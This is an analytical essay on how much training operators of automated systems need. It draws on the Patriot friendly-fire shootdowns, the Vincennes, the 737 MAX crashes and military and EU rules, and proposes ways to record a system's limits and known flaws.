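They traced the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without working out what those remaining duties were or whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected. Developers did not fully fix this flaw, and Hawley found that information about it never reached operator training or tactical procedures. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key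 crew positions.

The training taught crews to fight an air battle the way they set up the equipment, as a routine to master. The Army's own board of inquiry contrasted these "rote drills" with high-level judgement, and considered Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The British inquiry, however, called the crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Both descriptions can be true, because the crew had completed the Army's course, but that course, as the British inquiry also noted, concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on how to recognise a false alarm. Completing it showed that they could carry out the drills, but was little evidence that they could tell when the computer was wrong.

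The Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the operating philosophy, but attributed less of the problem to crews. It found that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, that air defence units shared too little information, and that a protocol designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to a sky with many friendly aircraft. The IFF problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It called for more operator control, which would require changes to software and displays as well as training. In an unclassified extract from its full report, quoted by Hawley, the board asks for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

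Neither group compared better-trained crews with worse-trained ones in the same situation. They argue for training by reconstructing what went wrong and assuming, plausibly, that crews who had practised with false alarms would have caught some of them.

### What the Army changed and what it did not

After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the Air Force first took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. This protected pilots, but a ballistic missile often lands before units can get approval. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when he wrote in 2017.

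Later reforms dealt with the crews. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught trainees to question the computer's classification of tracks. The Army also tried out a new command post, the Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centre of a Navy cruiser and intended to give the people who decide whether to fire a wider picture than two people in a van could have.

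An early test of these reforms went badly. A few years after the shootdowns, the Army tested new Patriot software together with the new command post. Hawley's team saw the test unit complete its preparatory training events without reaching the required standard of performance. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The problem had persisted, but the test cannot show whether the software or the crews were more to blame. Hawley warns that when testers use badly prepared crews, nobody can separate the system's faults from those of its operators.

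The Army's procedures help explain why training lagged. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager must submit a plan to fix it, and the independent evaluator tracks progress. The evaluator can also report faults in training to the commands responsible, but it believed it had no authority to demand a plan from them. Programme offices could therefore describe a problem as a training issue and leave it for later, and Hawley found that most problems labelled this way were never addressed.

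By 2017 the Army still had not substantially lengthened training. It routinely moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became fully proficient, and errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and the Vincennes

The Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, can do much the same things as Patriot. It can wait for a person to order each shot, or it can fire on its own at targets that meet set conditions unless someone stops it. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis crews can also switch on automatic functions one at a time, such as sending IFF queries within a certain area or removing clutter from the display.

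The Navy's Aegis crews include several qualified sailors who can identify radar tracks by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the IFF equipment might well be malfunctioning, and called combat systems training a "never-ending process". Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army biased its operators towards the machine, while the Navy biased its operators towards the human.

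The Navy's approach has not prevented disaster either. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They decided to fire about four minutes after first seeing the aircraft, and their two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The crew were under great stress because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Unlike the Patriot operators, who had believed incorrect information from their system, the Vincennes crew failed to take in correct data.

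This comparison, often used to show that sceptical crews also make mistakes, is weaker than it looks. The Navy manual dates from three years after the shootdown, so it is poor evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. A *Newsweek* investigation, cited by Ding, found that the ship's tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen to hold sticky notes. The Vincennes may show the effects of not learning to use a system well, rather than of well-trained people distrusting it.

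Aegis also presented its correct data poorly. Its display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work this out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis who had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator. The system may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew. When they asked about the old number, it belonged to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier elsewhere. Ding notes that this would explain why several people reported a descent, though there are other explanations, such as operators mistaking the falling range for a falling altitude.

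### Was it the training or the design?

Ding uses Aegis and Patriot to argue that how armed forces buy software is the main cause of such accidents. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and operators try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Operators get confusing displays, developers never learn how people will use the system, and faults that testers find go unrepaired.

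One of Ding's examples is a Patriot that failed to intercept a Scud in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding rightly treats this as a failure of communication between users and developers. It was equally a failure of training, because nobody taught operators about the known flaw, and an instruction to restart the computer regularly would also have helped.

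Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule Patriot. This holds if the crew that shot down the Tornado had ten seconds. It is less convincing if they had a full minute, the British inquiry's figure, which Ding also quotes. The inquiry thought that simply waiting would probably have been enough. Ding is more convincing when he says that training only deals with errors at the end of the process, whereas better development could remove them at the source.

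His wider theory is harder to test with the cases he chose. Three are accidents involving systems developed by the waterfall method. The fourth is a success, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which the Air Force planned with software its engineers continually revised with users. He does not compare accident rates across many systems of each type, and an airlift planning tool differs from a missile battery in many ways besides how it was developed. The cases show convincingly that late feedback left dangerous faults in place, but they do not show how many accidents a different process would prevent.

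In a 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, goes further in the same direction, calling the brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack of military AI "upstream design problems, not operator problems". ARI wants developers to prove their systems are reliable before winning a contract, and wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon fires. It says operators also need training, usable displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The five-second rule would probably have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had more than five seconds to decide, by the British estimate. The rule would also exempt defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, which could include a Patriot battery facing ballistic missiles.

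Hawley and Ding differ mostly in emphasis. Ding relies on Hawley's evidence for much of his Patriot case, and Hawley says that using automation safely requires better development as well as training and a willingness to doubt the system. The two shootdowns support each of them on different points.

| What went wrong | Could training have helped? | Who else could have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
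| Tornado: criteria for hostile missiles too broad | Yes, if crews knew of false alarms and had time to wait | Those who set the criteria |
| Tornado: aircraft's IFF failed without warning | Hardly | Designers of the aircraft's equipment |
| Tornado: battery lacked communications gear and IFF codes | Only by making the crew more cautious | Logistics staff and planners |
| F-18: interference created a false missile | Perhaps, if crews had practised with false tracks | Radar and software developers |
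| F-18: "ready" meant "fire" in automatic mode | Yes | Designers, and the commanders who chose the procedure |

Patriot showed its crews false targets mostly because of how it was designed and acquired. Inadequate training better explains why nobody caught them, especially in the F-18 case, where the order to bring launchers to ready led to a launch against a false track. Neither explains the missing radio equipment or the Tornado's silent IFF. Rewriting Patriot's software or replacing the military's IFF would have taken years, but before the war the Army could at least have told its crews that its own tests had shown Patriot sometimes mistook one kind of target for another.

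## Deciding how much training a system needs

Patriot's designers never worked out which duties their automation would leave to the crews. A buyer can avoid this by listing the duties a system will leave to its operators, and deciding how to handle each one, before signing a contract. Training is one of several options and is unsuitable for some duties.

### From duties to remedies

In *There's no "I" in HAT*, Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues adapt a method for analysing human teams so that it covers teams that include machines. An analyst describes every task, lists separately what people and machines do, and adds what each member must do to help the others. The analyst then notes which tasks depend on one another, ranks them by importance, and identifies the skills the critical ones require. Finally, the organisation trains or selects people for those skills, or divides the work differently.

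This produces a thorough list, but the ranking is based on the complexity of the task and team and the machine's level of responsibility. It does not account for how many seconds the operator has, or whether anyone could do the task in that time. The procedure below adds both considerations.

1. List every residual duty, including those that arise only when the machine fails and those that fall to planners or maintenance staff.
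2. Estimate how often one operator will face each duty. If it is rare, the operator will need simulated practice, repeated at intervals.
3. Measure how much time the operator has in the busiest minute of a shift. An average hides the moments when several duties arise at once.
4. Work out what a mistake costs in each direction, since stopping the machine wrongly can do as much harm as failing to stop it.
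5. Test whether the best available operators can do the duty under realistic conditions. If they can't, a longer course will not help anyone else.
6. Choose a remedy.

The value of a course is roughly the number of times the duty arises in a year, multiplied by the cost of a mistake and by how much the course reduces the chance of one. The reduction is the hardest to estimate because it requires a trial comparing trained and untrained operators. Where a mistake could kill someone, a buyer may prefer to set a minimum success rate and pay whatever it takes to reach it.

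| Remedy | When it fits | What the buyer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Train the operators | People can do the duty and get better at it with practice | Staff time, simulators, regular refreshers |
| Narrow the conditions of use | Failures cluster in conditions that planners can recognise beforehand | Some of the capability |
| Redesign the system | A confusing display, an awkward control or a late warning causes the mistakes | Money and time |
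| Add staff | One person could do each duty, but several arise together | Much of the saving in wages |
| Remove the duty | Nobody can do it, or the machine does better alone | The chance to catch the machine's errors |

Safety engineers usually rank remedies in a "hierarchy of controls". Removing a hazard comes first, and training comes near the bottom because it works only if people act correctly every time. Buyers are often tempted to reverse this order because a training course is easier to promise than a new design. ARI points out that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely fixed once it is in service. A buyer who wants to redesign the system or remove a duty therefore has to decide early.

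Redesigning a system can also increase the training its operators need. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) expects both displays and training requirements to become more complex as weapons gain autonomy. Dashboards that show how the AI reached its conclusion are a popular remedy, but Puscas warns that they make the operator's job more complicated and can weaken human control. Operators may also have to learn what the dashboard leaves out.

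### A patrol drone at three levels of autonomy

Suppose an army guards a supply depot with small drones that catch hostile drones by firing a net. The figures here are invented. Each patrol drone meets six apparently hostile aircraft in an eight-hour shift. When software identifies the aircraft, one in every 100 it flags as hostile is really a friendly delivery drone. Once in every 100 flying hours, a patrol drone loses its navigation signal and somebody has to land it by hand, which takes three minutes.

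| Illustrative figures | Steered by hand | Approved target by target | Watched in a group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones per operator | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Possible targets per shift | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Software's false flags | None, as the operator identifies targets | 1 every 17 shifts | 3 every 5 shifts |
| Time to decide | About 60 seconds | 20 seconds, then the drone lets the target go | 10 seconds, then the drone fires |
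| Emergency landings by hand | Part of normal flying | 1 every 12 or 13 shifts | 4 every 5 shifts |
| Main duties | Fly, search, identify, fire | Judge each flag, land after a failure | Choose which flags to check, stop false ones, land after failures, suspend the group |
| Main training content | Flying and aircraft recognition | How the software errs, practice with planted false flags, refreshers in flying | Dividing attention, mass attacks, when to suspend the group, flying |

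Most of the course for a hand-steered drone is flying practice. In Ukraine, hitting one target with a drone steered by video link takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Besides the pilot, they include an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Software that flies the drone changes the pilot's job but leaves the engineer's largely unchanged.

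Target-by-target approval adds to what the operator must learn. The operator no longer flies the drone on an ordinary day but still has to land it every two or three weeks, so they still need the flying course, and now need refreshers too. They also have to learn how the software goes wrong.

If the army staffs this post around the clock, the drone makes about 6,570 flags a year, of which about 66 are false. A course that raises the share of false flags operators catch from 50% to 80% would save about 20 friendly drones a year, worth $100,000 at $5,000 each. But if the course also makes operators more suspicious, so that they wrongly reject 2% of the genuine flags instead of 1%, another 65 hostile drones a year would get past. A course that teaches operators only to doubt flags could therefore leave the depot worse defended, so trainees need practice with genuine targets as well as false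 ones, and instructors should score both kinds of mistake.

The operator who watches ten drones gets plenty of practice, since most shifts include a false flag or an emergency landing, but has too little time. If five hostile drones arrive together and each flag takes four seconds to check, the operator can check two in the ten seconds before the patrol drones fire. Excellent training might cut each check to three seconds, which allows a third. The ten-second delay is twice the five-second minimum that ARI proposes for human decisions, but it is still too short because ARI's figure does not allow for several decisions at once. Emergency landings cause a similar conflict, because one of the other nine drones will flag a target during more than a quarter of them.

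Training cannot solve either problem, so the army needs other remedies. It could ban friendly drones from the airspace closest to the depot and let the patrol drones fire there without supervision, while requiring approval everywhere else. It could have the manufacturer fit the drones with parachutes that bring them down if they lose navigation. A second operator would also help, but would reduce the saving in staff. With the closed airspace and the parachutes, the group operator would no longer need to fly, and might need a shorter course than the operator who approves each target. The most autonomous version would then need less training than the middle one, but only because the army had removed two duties that people could not perform reliably.

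Buyers may be right to expect automation to reduce the total hours of training, but they would be wrong to cut the hours for each operator. Thirty drones steered by hand need 30 operators per shift, while three groups of ten need only three. If a hand pilot takes 60 hours to train and a group supervisor takes 200, the total falls from 1,800 hours to 600, even though each operator trains for more than three times as long.

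### When training needs fall

Lifts once had attendants who controlled the speed and lined the car up with each floor. Passengers in automatic lifts only have to press a button. They need no training because lifts are reliable and a lift that detects a fault can usually just stop. A small number of engineers and firefighters still have to free trapped passengers, but they have time to do it properly. A machine does not need a person ready to take over if it can reach a safe state by itself, which is much easier for a lift than for an aircraft in flight.

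People can also need less training when a machine's task has tight limits. A driverless airport train runs back and forth on a fenced track, where it won't meet cyclists. Its designers enforced the limits with walls and platform doors, so passengers don't have to know them. Limits that exist only in a manual reduce the need for training much less, because a person has to remember them and notice when the machine is about to cross one.

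Simplified controls are a harder test because the operator is still in charge of the vehicle and could die in a crash. In July 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its MOSAIC rule, which changed how it certifies light aircraft and what sport pilots may fly. The rule recognises aircraft with "simplified flight controls", in which the pilot directs where the aircraft goes while a computer moves the control surfaces and adjusts the power. The design must prevent a loss of control whatever the pilot does, and must let the pilot end or change the flight quickly and safely.

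This matters most for helicopters, which are difficult to fly because the pilot has to coordinate several controls at once. Sport pilots, whose certificate has lower minimum requirements than a private pilot's, previously could not fly helicopters. MOSAIC lets them do so, but only in helicopters with simplified controls. They still need training on the particular model and an instructor's endorsement.

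The FAA has therefore accepted that more automation can justify less training, on the strict condition that a simplified helicopter never requires its pilot to fly the conventional way. An ordinary autopilot would fail this condition because it can disconnect in turbulence, leaving an out-of-practice pilot to do the hardest flying. The pilot of a simplified helicopter still has to judge the weather, plan the fuel and choose a place to land, so the training for those duties remains. The rule is not evidence that the FAA's judgement about risk is correct. The parts on certifying aircraft took effect only in July 2026, too recently for accident figures to show how pilots with less training fare.

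### Limits set before launch

An off-the-loop weapon may still need trained operators, even though nobody can intervene in what it does. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control such a weapon by deciding beforehand where, when and against what it may act. Wood is replying to groups such as Human Rights Watch, which want humans to control each attack. Wood objects that this standard would rule out anti-missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It would also imply that soldiers do not control an anti-tank mine or a long-range shell, since they cannot supervise either when it strikes.

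Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may be moving but farmers are probably at home. They can set it to switch itself off after an hour, require several sensors to agree before it strikes, or load a list of markings it must not attack. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. On this view, people who are competently involved in the policy loop have meaningful control.

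Wood's argument depends on the competence of the people using the weapons. Wood says that merely launching a weapon is not enough, and that users must understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and assumes that the states using these weapons are trying to obey the law.

The person who sets the limits then has a great deal to know:

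- which objects the weapon confuses with its targets
- which of those objects are in the area, and at what hours
- how the ground and the weather affect each sensor
- how long all of this will stay true after launch

Tanks on soft ground cause little vibration, so a weapon that requires a vibration reading may ignore them. Users can switch off the vibration sensor, but they then lose one of the checks that protect other vehicles. Local knowledge matters just as much. Farmers sometimes harvest through the night, especially when rain is coming. A planner who understood the weapon perfectly but knew nothing about the harvest could follow Wood's advice to launch at night and send the weapon into a field of combine harvesters.

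Taking the operator off the loop moves the need for training to the planner, who can't correct mistakes after launch. Puscas lists three kinds of control that diplomats have discussed: limits on the weapon, limits on where it is used, and human interaction with it during use. Wood relies on the first two. Puscas values the third because it lets an operator step in when the plan no longer fits the situation. Wood's approach is therefore most convincing for short missions in places that planners can observe well, and much less so for a weapon that spends hours over a town. Wood partly concedes this, saying that users will probably need to take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact increase.

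Wood also separates having control from using it well. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle but is grossly negligent. An army could therefore show that a weapon is under control in Wood's sense without showing that its planners use that control well. It would need to test the planners separately. For example, it could give them an unfamiliar area and a weapon with known flaws, then check whether the limits they set would keep the weapon away from the wrong targets.

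A human who approves every strike may have less influence than a good planner. Wood worries about software that recommends targets because people who see its recommendation first tend to defer to it. At the depot, an officer who closes the airspace to friendly drones may save more of them than an operator who approves nearly everything the system flags.

### What American and European rules require

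The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires the services to certify their operators' training but does not specify how much training is enough. It sets no number of hours, test, pass mark or refresher interval, and leaves such details to the services and the department's own training policy. The January 2023 version also requires controls and displays to be "readily understandable to trained operators", but a manufacturer can defend a confusing screen by assuming a longer course. For new autonomous weapons that need a special review, three senior officials must also verify before fielding that the training is adequate and that operators and commanders use it.

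The directive also has gaps in its coverage. The group of ten drones would probably be exempt from the senior review as supervised defensive weapons, though the service would still have to certify their operators. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons in urgent cases. If the drones carried cameras instead of nets, the directive would not apply to them, although their operator would have just as much trouble landing one drone while watching the other nine.

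The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, although a defence official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A training officer who believed the official would prepare operators to approve individual targets, and might neglect the skills they need to supervise a weapon that fires by itself.

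The January 2023 version was still the latest in March, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it. The White House set an early September deadline for an update, with a review due every year after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. Senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter about the risks of a hasty rewrite, and asked how the department would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS wants the new version to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. That would make it clearer that headquarters staff who run such software need training too.

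A stricter text would help only if programmes followed it. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. Those guidelines are broader than the directive, so the finding does not show that the services are failing to certify operators.

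The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used only for military purposes, but it reaches many civilian employers. Three of its articles bear on training:

- Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. It has applied since February 2025.
- Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.
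- Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 26 is the most useful of these for an operator because it requires authority and support as well as training. A recruiter trained to spot the software's mistakes cannot correct them without the authority to overrule it. Like the American directive, though, the Act does not specify how an employer should measure competence.

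The original timetable applied most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed replacing employers' duty under Article 4 with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Employers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the original dates or Article 4. Under either version, an employer who names someone to oversee a system would still have to decide what share of its errors that person must be able to catch, and test whether they can.

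## Recording what a system was built for, where it fails and what has changed

Instructors can teach operators about a flaw only if somebody has told the instructors. The Army's testers knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it detected, but this never reached the crews' course. A boundary-and-flaw record is a short document meant to close that gap. It covers one version of one system and contains:

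- the intended task, and similar tasks the system was not built for
- the conditions in which somebody tested it, and on how many cases
- the inputs it relies on, such as sensors
- each known flaw
- the warning sign an operator would see
- what the operator should do about it
- what nobody has tested

The warning signs of an error are easy to leave out of the record because testers, who know the right answer, can count errors without them. Operators don't know the answer, so they need those signs to recognise an error.

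The recommended action also has to account for the flaw. Kahn and colleagues show that the 1991 Navy manual that warned Aegis crews about faulty IFF equipment also told them what to do if an aircraft gave no reply. Crews were to get as many air units as possible on to the contact and, if time was short, assume it was an enemy. The manual therefore gave a flaw, a sign and an action, but the fallback treated silence as hostile even though the manual had just warned that silence might mean broken equipment. A crew following it would have had grounds to fire at the Tornado in 2003. A ship under attack may have no better option, but its crew should know that following the rule will sometimes mean killing friendly forces.

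### Where the content comes from

Suppose a ferry port buys a camera that labels arriving vehicles as cars, vans, lorries or fuel tankers, so that loading staff can send tankers to the open deck. Before anyone installs it, engineers can find many of its flaws through failure-mode analysis, in which they go through the design and ask how each part could fail and what would happen if it did.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies this method to the points where a person and a machine exchange information. The analyst draws both sides' activities on one diagram, marks each exchange, and checks it against a general list of failures. The analyst then restates each failure in terms of the actual job and traces its causes and effects through the diagram. When the machine informs the person, the list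 comes from six questions, which the table applies to the camera.

| Property | Question | Possible failure of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | It mislabels one vehicle in 50 |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the tankers it misses have flat sides |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | One picture, processed twice, gets two labels |
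| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | The label flips as a lorry rolls forward |
| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubt and report it? | A guess looks the same on screen as a near-certainty |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the design boundary? | Accuracy collapses in thick fog |

The analyst also asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended. Port staff might start using the labels to choose which vehicles to search, even though nobody tested the camera for that job.

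Larwood and colleagues work through the example of an invented assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Controllers who can't understand a recommendation in time may learn to ignore the assistant, or may follow it anyway. Tracing the problem back suggests two causes: unusual data near the design boundary, and a landing order that keeps changing with tiny changes in the data. The example shows how the method works, but not how many real failures it would find, so the method's results are best treated as a first draft of the record.

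Tests then add error rates to the record, and incident reports add failures that the analysts missed. Operators also make discoveries, including workarounds they may never mention to an engineer. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want training to include a feedback loop from operators to the software. What operators report should also go into the record, because the record's owner can add a warning in a day, while a software fix may take months.

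After a summer in use, the port's record might look like this:

| Entry | Ferry port camera, version 3 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Intended task | Label vehicles as car, van, lorry or fuel tanker. Not for choosing vehicles to search. |
| Tested conditions | 10,000 vehicles, April to September, by day and under floodlights, mostly in dry weather or light rain |
| Inputs | One camera above the lane. No cargo papers or weights. |
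| Test results | 98% of vehicles correct. 12 of 400 tankers labelled as lorries. |
| Flaw 1 (from tests) | Labels flat-sided tankers as lorries: 9 errors in 25 |
| Sign and action | Orange hazard plate on a "lorry". Stop it and read the cargo papers. |
| Flaw 2 (from loading staff) | Repeats the previous label when low sun hits the lens |
| Sign and action | Washed-out picture. Sort vehicles by eye until it clears. |
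| Too little tested | Snow: no vehicles. Fog: 60 vehicles with no errors, but only two were tankers. |
| Owner and last change | Port safety manager, 4 October |

The camera missed 3% of all tankers, but 36% of flat-sided ones and only 0.8% of the rest. Staff who know this can concentrate on a few vehicles instead of doubting every label. As well as reading about the problem, they would need practice in spotting those vehicles on a busy morning.

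### Why learned systems are harder to document

If the port used a scale that flagged every vehicle over 3.5 tonnes, an engineer could read that rule in the program. The camera, however, learned to recognise tankers from labelled pictures, so there is no written definition an engineer could check to see where it will fail. Its limits are statistical, meaning that errors become more likely the more conditions differ from those in its training pictures.

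Conditions also combine, and five kinds of weather, four kinds of light, six body shapes and three levels of dirt make 360 combinations. The 10,000 test vehicles would average about 28 for each, but most would fall into a few common combinations, and others would have no vehicles at all. Some failures will therefore appear only in use. Larwood and colleagues suggest alerting operators when a system nears the boundary, or adding a safety margin around it. They note, however, that a system may have trouble detecting the boundary, and that how to validate one is still an open research question.

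The record can state what happened in the tests and how much that proves. The camera missed 12 of 400 tankers, so its true miss rate is probably between 1.7% and 5.2%, provided that future tankers resemble the ones tested. It made no errors on 60 vehicles in fog, but a camera that mislabelled nearly 5% of vehicles in fog would still have a one in 20 chance of passing that test. The two tankers tested in fog prove almost nothing, since a camera that missed half of all tankers in fog would get both right a quarter of the time. The port should therefore write "too little tested" for fog and tell staff to check vehicles by eye when fog comes in.

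Rule-based software is easier to describe, but its maker still has to choose to describe it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

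On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered nearly every push before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 gave an even larger false reading. That aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

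The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault the day before. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The captain later reported several warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew never heard about the remedy. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after collecting an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

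Those records also show why pilots knew nothing about MCAS. Boeing had agreed in 2011 to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

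In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. To fly the MAX, experienced 737 pilots then needed only a computer-based course that the FAA estimated would take about two hours.

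In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA, airlines or pilots.

The manual was also wrong about an alert that should have appeared when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. It planned a fix for 2020 and never sent airlines the notice it had drafted. A year after the discovery, Lion Air's manual still described the alert as if it worked, so a pilot who saw no alert could reasonably have assumed that the sensors agreed. The FAA said its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it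 was part of the approved design.

#### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly notice MCAS moving the stabiliser and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches and then trimming the aircraft by hand. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that caused it. In the real flights, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews in both accidents and the crew of the flight the day before the Lion Air crash did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

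According to the NTSB, pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 redesign, and Boeing left the hazard's severity rating unchanged. But the committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and combined failures. A failure-mode analysis of the crew's part in the interaction should look for the combination that was missing, a false reading together with all the alarms it triggers.

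#### Design or disclosure?

Disclosure might have saved the first aircraft, since a crew with the same fault had landed safely after good advice. The second crash is evidence that disclosure alone was not enough. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off, though it did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The data suggest that they later restored power to the trim motor, after which MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

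This is an imperfect test of disclosure, because the directive was incomplete and reading it can't replace practice. But a design that compared the two sensors could have rejected the false reading on both flights, whatever the pilots knew. The dangerous design was therefore the more basic cause, and the lack of disclosure left the pilots much less chance to compensate for it.

Better records might also have changed the design. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. A record of inputs, flaws and test results would have included these facts.

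After the first crash, Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS. On 1 March 2019, nine days before the second crash, the FAA replied that this might not be enough. It grounded the MAX on 13 March. When the FAA cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to both the design and the training. The new software compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. Pilots had to train in a full flight simulator, where they saw MCAS activate and practised handling a runaway stabiliser and a false angle-of-attack reading.

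### When an update moves the errors

Pilots saw the MAX as an update to an aircraft they already knew. Software updates can also make an operator's mental model wrong, even when they improve the software.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with online workers who played a 150-round game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead get the correct answer another way and earn nothing. Marvin's errors followed a rule that workers could learn from experience, such as failing on every blue square. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

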